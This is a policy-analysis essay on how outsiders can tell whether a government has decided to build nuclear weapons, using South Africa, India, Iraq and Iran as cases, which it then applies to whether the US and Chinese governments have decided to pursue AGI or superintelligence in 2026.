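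In October 2026 influential officials were openly calling for a bomb. Sharifi reports in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that Ali Khamenei's death may not have cancelled his religious ruling, but it has weakened the political taboo. In *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, Zamirirad (2026) sees Iran's doctrine changing from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. Some Iranian commentators have recommended a policy of ambiguity, under which Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stop releasing official information about its nuclear abilities. The reformist newspaper Shargh warned that Saddam Hussein had tried something similar and provoked an invasion.

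Deliberate ambiguity would make Iran's intentions even harder to judge, because inspectors would lose access and Iran would have a reason to look as if it might have decided to build a weapon, whether or not it had. Israel may not wait for a clearer answer. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment* reports that Israeli military intelligence plans to brief Defense Minister Israel Katz on Iran's economic crisis and the risk of escalation, amid warnings that the time available for a strike is running out.

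## Telling an undecided state from one hiding a decision

American intelligence agencies reported for years that Ali Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, but a skeptic could always reply that they had missed the order. The judgment that a state is undecided is hard to refute because it can explain most of what spies find. If they find no order, it is because none was given, and if the state adds centrifuges, it is only making a bomb easier to build later. A government that had decided to build one and hidden the decision well would leave much the same evidence.

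The opposite verdict, that a state has decided and is hiding it, can be just as hard to disprove. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, said that Khamenei was holding back the order until Iran had enough centrifuges and protected sites to be safe from an Israeli strike. Zenko pointed out in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* that, if Barak was right, American intelligence no longer had an order to watch for. Under Barak's theory, the lack of an order was a sign of cunning. But the theory also implied that the order would come once Iran felt safe. By March 2025 Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow, which Israel would struggle to destroy alone, and American agencies still saw no order. Barak could answer that Khamenei never felt safe enough, but his theory would be worth little if it needed many such answers.

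Official statements don't help either. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, announced in August 1988 that his country could make a nuclear weapon if it wanted to. South Africa had already built several by then, but an undecided hedger could truthfully have made the same announcement.

### Evidence that would refute "undecided"

An analyst who calls a state undecided should say beforehand which evidence would overturn that judgment and how likely anyone is to find it. South Africa is a useful guide because its government later admitted to its weapons program. The details in the last column come mostly from *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on the foreign pressure against that program.

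| Evidence | Chance that outsiders see it | What happened in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| An order to build | Very low without a source near the top | P. W. Botha, by then prime minister, approved seven weapons in July 1979 |
| A budget for weapons | Low, because a small program disappears among other spending | About 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s |
| A dedicated organization | Low to moderate, since staff and guards have to move | Armscor, the state arms company, took over in 1979 |
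| Production of weapon components | Low, because the work is small and indoors | A special factory, Kentron Circle, which the CIA seems never to have identified |
| Military planning for use | Low for documents, higher for training and special handling | Botha, as defense minister, approved a strategy in April 1978 |

An order to build would be conclusive evidence of a decision, and component production would be nearly conclusive. Levite and Dalton hold that a state with finished cores and components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled them. The other items are weaker evidence, because a government can pay for design work or write plans without having decided to build, as Park may have done.

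Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, are more hopeful about military preparations as evidence. They concede that single signs are hard to detect and somewhat ambiguous, but they think several signs together are compelling evidence of intent and even of a timeline. Some preparations are more visible than one might expect, because special handling of a few missiles or bombers stands out from the routine handling of the rest. In several historical cases, the preparations also began years before the weapon was ready.

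South Africa doesn't fit that pattern well. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, dates the country's three-phase strategy to April 1978. According to NTI, the government would first keep its capability ambiguous, then reveal it to a power such as the United States to get help, and finally declare it openly or test a device. It would threaten to use the weapons in battle only as a last resort. This strategy required a device that would explode, but at first an aircraft didn't need to be able to carry it. South Africa completed its first device in late 1979 and its first deliverable bomb in December 1982, so an agency waiting for bomber crews to train would have been about three years late.

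Outsiders will therefore probably miss most of the evidence that would refute a verdict of "undecided". The verdict can still be refuted in principle, so it is not empty. But the less likely an agency would be to detect a hidden decision, the less its failure to find anything should lower its estimate that one exists.

### Four states with similar signs

The two test shafts that Soviet satellites photographed in the Kalahari desert in 1977 seemed to prove that South Africa intended to build nuclear weapons. One American official was "99 percent certain" that the construction was for an atomic test, according to the Nuclear Museum. But NTI reports that South Africa still lacked the uranium for a bomb, so its scientists planned a "cold" test for that August, with a depleted uranium core that could not explode, and a real test for 1978.

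It is also unclear whether the government had decided on a weapon. Its scientists had official approval from 1971 to study nuclear explosives for mining, and sources collected by NTI disagree about when this became a weapons program. A 1983 American intelligence report put the change in 1973, and F. W. de Klerk, the president who later revealed the program, put it in 1974. Waldo Stumpf, a former head of the atomic energy corporation, said the purpose did not officially change until 1977, and Armscor officials said it changed in October 1978. These sources may be dating different events, such as a prime minister's approval and a formal change of instructions.

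The best evidence comes from inside the program. After the site was discovered, Andre Buys, a scientist who later led Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, asked Botha whether the government wanted nuclear weapons or only the ability to show that it could make them. Botha replied that it wanted weapons. Buys may not have been told of an earlier decision, since secret programs withhold information from their staff. But if a senior scientist had to ask, satellite images could hardly have revealed the answer. Outsiders needed a source who had heard Botha's reply, and they don't appear to have had one. In 1978 the CIA admitted that it was "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to".

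India's 1974 explosion was a much stronger signal than an unused test shaft, but anyone who took it as a decision to arm would have been wrong for over a decade. The absence of a stockpile of weapon components could have corrected the error. Once India had those components, it could have assembled a bomb in hours or days, although it did not test again until 1998.

Taiwan's officials named the threshold as their goal. Levite and Dalton rely for this on a history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker subtitled *Nuclear Weapons On-Demand*. Such a statement is good evidence if officials made it to one another, but much weaker if they made it to American diplomats, who would have found it less alarming than a plan to build weapons. An analyst can also check the statement against what the program did. A program that aims at the threshold should stop before making cores and components, so one that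 goes on to make them has a different aim, regardless of what its officials once wrote.

The mistake went further in Iraq, which had no active program in 2002 to be undecided about. American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's weapons work in the early 1990s, and Treverton recalls that it was determined not to do so again. Pressure from the White House can't fully explain the error, because opponents of the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, as did the intelligence services of European governments that had no plans to join it. Evidence that could have corrected this belief was available in Iraq, where international inspectors returned in November 2002. By March 2003, when the invasion began, the IAEA had reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. Treverton doubts that even a well-argued case for Iraq's innocence would have slowed the invasion.

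In all four cases, the most visible evidence was a poor guide to what the government had decided. Botha's spoken reply, India's missing components and the empty sites in Iraq were much harder to see, and the last two are absences that only a thorough search could establish.

### The Nuclear Firewall and the five Cs

Dalton, Levite and four co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment tried to make such searches systematic. Their Nuclear Firewall is a method for separating weapons work from other nuclear work. They developed it with technical and policy experts from states with and without nuclear weapons and tried it on historical cases. It rates activities and whole programs as green for peaceful, yellow for ambiguous or red for work strongly associated with weapons, and tracks how the ratings change over time.

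The analysis looks beyond fissile material to eight areas of weapons research, including detonators, high explosives and neutron generators. It treats a state active in all eight as far more worrying than one active in one or two. Dalton and colleagues would count an implosion test on depleted uranium as a serious sign even if nobody had seen any bomb material, since the state might get the material late or from abroad.

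Analysts also check whether a state has what its innocent explanation for a suspicious activity would require. A genuine fuel program needs a factory that turns enriched uranium into reactor fuel, and a genuine space program needs ground stations to receive signals from its satellites. An enrichment plant without the factory, or a rocket without the stations, suggests a cover story. If officials say that neutron generators are for surveying oil wells, there should be a serious oil business nearby, and the state should not need timing more precise than surveying requires.

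The "5Cs" organize these questions. Inspectors already check the *correctness* and *completeness* of a state's declarations. The Firewall adds *compatibility* (whether each activity suits its stated purpose), *cohesion* (whether separate activities together form a route to a weapon) and *consistency* (whether the program has the normal features of a civil one).

South Africa in the autumn of 1977 is a good test case because *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) contains declassified records of much of what American analysts knew.

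South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors covered only some of its facilities, including Safari-1, a research reactor supplied by the United States. The available record shows no false declaration about that reactor. In a cable to its embassies, the government denied any intention to develop a weapon (South African Department of Foreign Affairs, 1977), but the cable was a diplomatic statement, not a safeguards declaration.

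The pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba was not subject to inspection. This left a large gap in what inspectors could see, but it was not a violation, because South Africa had no duty to declare the plant. The IAEA would have learned almost nothing from the two questions it normally asks.

**Compatibility.** In November 1976 CIA analysts studied published photographs of the plant and judged that it could enrich uranium above 20 percent, though they foresaw no need for it to do so. South Africa could have answered that its Safari-1 reactor ran on uranium enriched to 90 percent, which Washington had stopped supplying. The desert shafts were harder to explain. The cover story was drilling for water, but local farmers knew there was none there. Nuclear explosives for mining would have been a better excuse, but the government had ruled it out by denying that the site was for nuclear explosions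 of any kind.

**Cohesion.** An enrichment plant can supply the material for a bomb, and a state would test one in a deep shaft. Outsiders could see facilities for the first and last steps toward a weapon, but not the device itself. This is probably the most incriminating of the five results.

**Consistency.** Five years after South Africa announced its new enrichment process, American analysts still could not say exactly how it worked. The country had ordered two power reactors, and the Firewall treats fewer than ten as a weak commercial reason for a country to make its own fuel. South Africa was also isolated, threatened and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A commercial explanation was still plausible because it mined a great deal of uranium and could earn more by selling it enriched.

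An analyst using the 5Cs would probably, and rightly, have rated the program red, because the 5Cs detect an orientation toward weapons. But the rating would have been the same whether Vorster had chosen a weapon in 1974 or nobody had decided until Botha answered Buys, so it could not show whether anyone had yet decided to build.

Military preparations are also hard to read as evidence of a decision. Dalton and colleagues say that they can point beyond latency and even hedging, but nine years later Levite and Dalton listed preparation of the armed forces among the attributes of a threshold state. They expect it to be incomplete in a state that has not gone further. An analyst would then have to judge how much preparation is too much for a hedger, and nobody has a tested scale for that.

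This limit matters less for the designers' purpose. They meant a bad rating to start a conversation with the state, not to justify punishment, so they accept many false alarms. They also built a trial algorithm that scores a state's capability as the share of the necessary activities it has worked on, but they lacked the resources to validate it. A government that used a red rating to choose bombing targets would be relying on the method for far more than its designers intended.

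### What analysts can judge without a decision

If a state has not decided whether to build a weapon, an analyst can still estimate how much work remains before it has one, who could order that work, and what would lead them to order it.

The amount of work a state has left is usually the easiest thing to estimate. Levite and Dalton recommend the 5Cs partly because they show what a state still lacks. The estimate should cover every part of a weapon, since a state with plenty of uranium and no warhead design may be further away than one with a finished design and too little uranium. It also depends on whether the state would rush openly or work in secret, which is presumably slower. In August 1977, this approach would have made South Africa look less urgent than the test site did. The Valindaba plant produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and enough for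 one device only in November 1979, so Washington had over two years, whatever Pretoria intended.

Analysts can also identify who has the authority to order a weapon, and who may have it next. A small circle of security officials controlled South African policy, and the defense minister who told Buys that the aim was weapons became prime minister in October 1978. A change of that kind is public, as are most elections and many successions, though the new leader's views may not be. Levite and Dalton suggest asking how widely the present and likely future leaders share the motive for a weapon, and whether outsiders could strengthen those who argue for restraint.

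Triggers are often public too. In 1975 Portugal's withdrawal from Angola and Mozambique deprived South Africa of friendly neighbors, Cuban troops arrived in Angola, and Congress ended secret American support for South Africa's intervention there. Analysts could tell from these events, without secret intelligence, that South Africa felt more threatened. Among American allies today, the likeliest trigger is doubt about Washington's protection. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that his country should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and in June Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its energy law. Neither was a decision to build a weapon, but both give analysts reason to watch these countries.

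Watching for triggers is useful only if analysts write down beforehand which events matter and how much each would raise the chance of a decision. Otherwise they will find a trigger for every decision afterwards and forget the events that led to nothing. Iran's restraint after the 2025 strikes is a reason not to assume that a trigger will lead to a decision.

In the example of the invented state with surplus enrichment, the careful analyst put the probability that the state had secretly decided to build at 20 percent after the enrichment came to light. Suppose a well-placed source then reports that there is no order to build. If there were no order, the source would have a 95 percent chance of saying this. If there were one, the chance would be 30 percent, because the source might have missed it or been deceived. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a secret decision falls to about 7 percent.

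The report then starts to go out of date. If an undecided state has a 10% chance of deciding each year, about 8 of the 80 percentage points on "undecided" will have moved to "decided" after a year.

| | Civil | Undecided | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the surplus enrichment | 11% | 70% | 20% |
| After the source reports no order | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| One year later, with no further news | 13% | 72% | 15% |

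After about nineteen months, the probability that the state has decided is back to what it was before the source spoke, although the source was probably right. If the state loses its ally and the chance of a decision rises to 0.5 a year, this takes only about three months. An agency with one good source should therefore question that source again soon after such a trigger, instead of repeating last year's finding.

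### Acting early or waiting for proof

A government that fears a neighbor's program can treat the decision as already made and apply sanctions, sabotage or force, but this may bring about the decision it fears. Buys described South Africa's reaction to the 1977 crisis this way: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* argues that the threats against South Africa were believable and severe but came without a believable promise that they would stop. Pretoria was under pressure over apartheid as well as its nuclear program, and its leaders concluded that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not end the sanctions. They promised President Jimmy Carter that they would not test, then continued the program in secret. When Carter's national security adviser proposed that the main aim should be to learn what South Africa was really doing,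 Carter wrote in the margin that it should be to "assure no test". South Africa did not test, but American intelligence lost track of the program.

It is less certain that the pressure caused the decision. Botha had asked for guidelines on producing nuclear weapons in July 1977, before Washington confronted South Africa in August. According to an American assessment that month, there was some hope of preventing a test but very little of stopping the program in the long run. Much of the testimony that sanctions left no alternative also comes from people who built the bombs and had reason to put some of the blame on others. The crisis may have made Botha more committed to a choice he was already close to making.

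Waiting for proof has also failed in the past. Outsiders suspected throughout the 1980s that South Africa had nuclear bombs, but they had no confirmation until 1993, when de Klerk announced that the country had built them and since dismantled them. With a threshold state, even three to six months is too long to wait. Levite and Dalton find that leaders usually put off acting anyway, hoping for better information or for the problem to fall to a successor. American officials debated China's program before its first test, and later North Korea's, without reaching a conclusion. Israel still held back long after Iran had passed the enrichment limit that Netanyahu announced at the United Nations in 2012. Leaders also doubt that bombing achieves much, since it may only delay a program and lead a government that was still debating whether to build a weapon to build one.

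Which danger is greater depends on the probabilities. Suppose that pressure has a 50 percent chance of making the invented state give up if it has already decided to build a bomb, but doubles the yearly chance that it will decide to build one if it is undecided, from 10 to 20 percent. Before the source's report, pressure lowers the probability that the state will be committed to a bomb in a year's time from 27 to 24 percent. Just after the report, pressure raises that probability from 15 to 20 percent, because the state is now less likely to have decided and more likely to be undecided. A year later, with no fresh news, pressure makes almost no difference. The figures are made up, but they show that a moderate change in the evidence can reverse the right policy, and that a government that ignores the possibility of indecision will see only the benefit of pressure.

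Some policies work reasonably well whether a state is undecided or hiding a decision. Levite and Dalton think that banning threshold status is politically, legally and technically infeasible, but that states at or near the threshold should have to be more transparent. They would require a demonstrated commercial need for significant work with fissile material. Enrichment above 20 percent and plutonium separation would come under a special regime with agreed stockpile limits. Governments could phase out uranium metal casting, with extra checks on any exceptions. A standing body under the UN Security Council could investigate suspected weaponization, which the IAEA normally can't. States that accepted more openness would get easier access to nuclear technology.

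These duties are attractive because they don't require anyone to establish what a cabinet has decided. An undecided state can accept them without renouncing its option to build a weapon. If it later decides to build, it will have to visibly break a rule or set up a second program in secret, either of which takes time and may give warning. Unlike sanctions for a presumed decision, these duties also leave the state with something to lose if it decides to build.

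They would not catch everyone, because centrifuge plants have become easier to hide and a government can pretend to cooperate. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders kept up talks with the IAEA about inspecting a new enrichment plant while a secret committee advised dragging them out for as long as possible. Refusal is also ambiguous. Pik Botha told President Ronald Reagan in 1981 that joining the treaty would end speculation about a South African bomb, and that this speculation was a valuable deterrent. South Africa already had a device by then, but a hedger hiding only its weakness could have made the same argument.

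Politics may be the larger obstacle. Levite and Dalton expect states without nuclear weapons to resist new burdens while the nuclear powers expand their arsenals, and they accept that the rules would have to apply to allies as well as enemies. A rule that bound Iran but exempted South Korea's submarine fuel would look like another judgment about whose intentions to trust.

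## What governments have decided about advanced AI

Many Americans who worry about advanced AI believe their country can't slow its development because China won't slow down either. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes this reasoning and notes that the people who rely on it often admit they are not experts on China. The reasoning depends on a judgment about the Chinese government's intentions. If Beijing has decided to build the most powerful AI it can, that decision is a fact others could discover, even if it is well hidden. But Beijing may not have decided, and American policy may then rest on a mistaken assumption that it has.

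An outsider might suspect a government of three different decisions: to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task; to use AI for a forbidden military purpose, such as launching a major attack with no human involved; or to break an agreed limit on how powerful its AI systems can be. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. For example, China's latest Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes connects with AI and autonomous systems. China openly wants AI in its armed forces, but a country can want that without wanting superintelligence.

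By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no limit on the power of their AI systems. Since there is no announced limit to break, most suspicion concerns the decision to build advanced AI.

A decision to pursue advanced AI is harder to define than a decision to build a bomb. Officials and companies mostly speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes as the point where AI matches or outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without the same connotations. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says Chinese laboratories use it for a system "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. A government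 could sincerely pursue AGI in this sense without ever having considered superintelligence.

### The case that Beijing is set on AGI

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, makes the fullest argument that China's leaders have chosen to pursue AGI, tracing the goal through eight years of official documents. In 2017 a plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, listed models and theory for general AI among its research targets. In 2018 President Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. Two ministries and the city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Shanghai started its own AGI program, and Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, to seize the opportunity and win the advantage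 in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Most of the documents in this series that name AGI come from cities, provinces and research institutes, which can't commit the country. The Jamestown article concedes that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term, and it calls his 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". The AI Plus milestones are also weak evidence of a commitment to AGI, because they are targets for how widely people use AI, and China could meet them with systems far short of AGI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives them as 70 percent penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

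The evidence from China's central government is better. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* reports that the Politburo explicitly stressed the development of AGI in the spring of 2023. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 then called on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. This sentence carries more weight than the Japanese Foreign Ministry's 1969 paper on keeping the means to build a bomb, because the national legislature adopted the plan and such plans shape budgets and officials' priorities for years.

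Chinese companies are more direct about their aims. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading lab, has the same goal, and that other firms talk to investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Chorzempa acknowledges that he is an outlier in thinking Chinese firms are this committed. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so Liang's ambition is no longer entirely private, though a government can own a share of a company for its prestige or profits without sharing its founder's goal.

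### The case that Beijing has not chosen

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment accepts that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. But he thinks Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge range of industries, while Americans interpret every advance as a step toward AGI. China, he told Thompson, "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". If he is right, China's leaders have not secretly decided for or against AGI and may come to want it, which is much the same kind of indecision that mattered for nuclear weapons.

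The wording of the Five-Year Plan supports him. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that "exploring pathways" implies no near date and no confidence in any one route. The same passage of the plan calls for general models alongside specialized industrial ones. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers are doing so well. Chinese planners often attach a number and a year to a goal they have settled on, as they did for AI Plus, but they attached neither to AGI.

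Suppose a leadership set on AGI would certainly have put such a sentence in the plan, and there was a two-in-three chance that an undecided one would have. An analyst who had estimated a 30 percent chance that Beijing was set on AGI should then raise that estimate only to 39 percent. If a leadership set on AGI would probably have written something firmer, the sentence might lower the estimate.

China's emphasis on applications is weaker evidence against an interest in AGI than skeptics tend to assume, because a leadership that wanted AGI might also fill its factories with robots. The Jamestown article argues that spreading AI through the economy and pushing for breakthroughs reinforce each other, since useful products bring in money and political support for the research. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise finds that China's scientists see no contradiction between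 practical AI and AGI. Many of them expect AGI to come from "embodied" AI, systems that act in the physical world and learn from it. A platform planned in Wuhan in 2021 was meant to lead to AGI that China could control by itself.

This is a problem for American analysts in particular. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, argues that each country imagines AGI arriving through what it already has, chips in the United States and manufacturing in China. An analyst who looks only for enormous data centers could miss a Chinese decision to pursue AGI through robotics, while one who has read the embodied-AI literature could mistake an ordinary robot factory for evidence of that decision.

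China's modest spending is also hard to interpret. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that an early state "AI megaproject" cost only $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese development to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. China is short of advanced chips. A government that would build AGI as soon as it had the chips has already decided to build it, just as a government waiting only for plutonium has already decided to build a bomb. Until it had the chips, it would look much like a government with no interest in AGI.

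In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi praised open-source AI and the use of AI in industry, and he did not mention AGI or superintelligence (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He called for AI to be "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, believes this was Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI specifically. But she cautions that "control" has meant many things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Xi also had reason to sound responsible, because he was promoting a new international AI organization based in Shanghai.

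The Party's fear of losing power could lead it either to avoid AGI or to pursue it. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the regime worries most about AI turning against it, which would be a good reason not to build a system smarter than any human. The Jamestown article predicts the opposite response, in which the Party pursues AGI to keep the technology under its control.

In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further than Xi had. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this danger. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Still, it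 is no longer plausible that Beijing is unaware of the idea of superintelligence.

China's leaders have clearly decided to spread AI through the economy and the armed forces and to depend less on foreign technology. The national plan commits them to exploring AGI, which is close to what a nuclear hedger does when it keeps the option to build a weapon. No public evidence so far shows that they have ordered a system that surpasses humans, or set a condition under which they would. As Thompson says, it is now less certain that China is uninterested in AGI, but that is mostly because of what its companies want.

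### Who would decide in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI and proposed to win it through lighter regulation, faster data center construction and exports of American technology. The plan included no instruction to build AGI. The Wire China found the administration fairly skeptical about AGI that year and more concerned with keeping American technology ahead worldwide.

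Some American officials have a strong reason to want superintelligence. VandeHei says the prevailing view is that the first nation to reach it "wins everything". Sheehan attributes a similar view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has said that it would be "all over" if the United States lost AI to China. These beliefs explain why a government might order such a system built, but they don't show that any government has done so.

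In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb with public money, under the Army and with the president's approval. Prominent think tanks have made similar proposals, according to The Wire China. People don't usually campaign for a program that they know exists, but a foreign analyst could easily take these proposals as a sign of what Washington is doing. The nearest thing to such a program so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump ordered in November 2025. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI.

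In September 2026 the US government's words for AI became a poor guide to its aims. Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order on September 29 made the change official and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. Anyone counting references to superintelligence in federal documents that autumn would have found an alarming increase caused only by the change of name.

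American companies have themselves announced a decision to build advanced AI. The Wire China's article argues that they are the ones racing to AGI. They hire the researchers, buy the chips and choose what to train, and they don't need the president's approval. On the day of the executive order, the White House obtained a safety agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other firms, but it was voluntary and left most of the choices to the companies.

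Whether the government has also decided to build superintelligence depends on whether knowingly encouraging companies to build it counts as a decision. Belmark's fictional president in effect decided to build a weapon by knowingly funding its components. Trump's government likewise knows what the companies are trying to do and promotes it. But the companies aren't officials carrying out a policy, and the government never had to choose between superintelligence and something less. Washington seems to have decided to help American firms win without deciding whether the goal is superintelligence. This distinction may not reassure Chinese officials, since the firms may build it either way.

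Beijing has a similar relationship with DeepSeek and Moonshot, though it can probably direct its companies more easily than Washington can. If Beijing could easily stop these companies from pursuing an ambition but lets them continue, it comes closer to sharing that ambition.

### What the two leaders agreed in autumn 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue just before Xi visited Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, 2026, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*). According to the Chinese summary, Xi said that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse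 of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*. It did produce two almost identical announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. In both, the governments promised a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "SI" and the Chinese State Council called it "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry, however, said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", as *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports.

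Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent gave the only concrete example in a CNBC interview, saying the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, as summarized in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

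| Words | Who used them | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Further meetings |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | A way to talk, with no announced duty to report anything |
| AI "always under human control" | Xi | Nothing specific, since he did not define control |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | At most, an attempt to agree on some |
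| No autonomy for major military actions | Bessent, speaking for both leaders | Human involvement, to an unstated degree |

Bessent's example is the closest of these to a limit that a government could secretly break. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since an autonomous drone that picked its own target in a skirmish would break the first but might well satisfy the second. The brief Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves "manufacture" undefined, but at least it has a signed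 text, and diplomats have had decades to work out what counts as a breach.

None of these statements restricts what either country may build. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, so either government could decide to build superintelligence without contradicting anything it had said. Trump's public position on guardrails changed in under two months, so an intelligence report that described it accurately in September would have been out of date by late November.

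### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Governments ordered, paid for or closely supervised nearly all the nuclear work in Japan, South Korea and Iran. With AI, companies make many of the choices that bring a country closer to superintelligence, and officials may learn of them afterwards. This makes indecision more common, because a government can acquire an advanced capability without anyone asking it to decide. Governments also have less to hide, since firms announce their goals to attract investors and staff. But a rival could mistake a company's ambition for a national plan.

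AI capabilities can also appear without anyone intending them. Huxiu's *AI发展警告* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI is grown more than it is designed and that the results of large training runs surprise even the people who make it. A company that trains a model to write better software may find that the model has also become much better at breaking into foreign networks, which gives the country that capability before its leaders have considered whether they want it. Nuclear programs don't work this way. Even the South Korean scientists who apparently enriched uranium without the government's knowledge came nowhere near the amount a weapon needs.

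The lack of a clear endpoint has a similar effect. A nuclear device either explodes or doesn't, and someone has to approve building it. There is no agreed test for when AI surpasses humans in every domain, and each new model may look like a modest improvement on the last. Leaders could reach superintelligence by approving, or just not stopping, a series of ordinary steps. They would then never have met to decide on it, and an outsider would find no record of such a meeting, even in the archives.

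General AI models also remove much of the work of turning a capability into a weapon. In a nuclear program, a state that has secretly decided to build a weapon should start to look different from a hedger during that work. But the same AI model that repairs a bank's software can look for weaknesses in an enemy's, and switching tasks may require little more than new instructions and access. This applies less to drones or missile defenses, which require sensors, testing and trained crews.

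The innocent explanation is harder to check as well. Iran's surplus enrichment looked suspicious because analysts could work out how much fuel its reactor needed. They have no comparable figure for how much computing power a country needs if it wants AI in 90 percent of its economy. Ordinary commerce can therefore justify almost every step that a decision to build would require, so a government can take most of those steps while still undecided.

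How soon a government's decision produces results depends on what it decides. If it wants a new system that surpasses humans, it still needs chips, electricity and months of training. VandeHei puts China about half a year behind the best American models, and a shortage of chips can't be fixed quickly. If the government only wants to use an existing model for a new purpose, it may have results within days. Recursive self-improvement could also shorten the time needed to build new systems. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help.

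A late decision is much more dangerous to others when it can be carried out quickly, because a correct report that a rival is undecided would not protect them for long. Suppose an intelligence service has a 20 percent chance each month of discovering an order the rival has given. If the order takes six months to carry out, the service has a 74 percent chance of discovering it in time. If it takes one month, the chance is 20 percent, and if it takes a week, about 5 percent.

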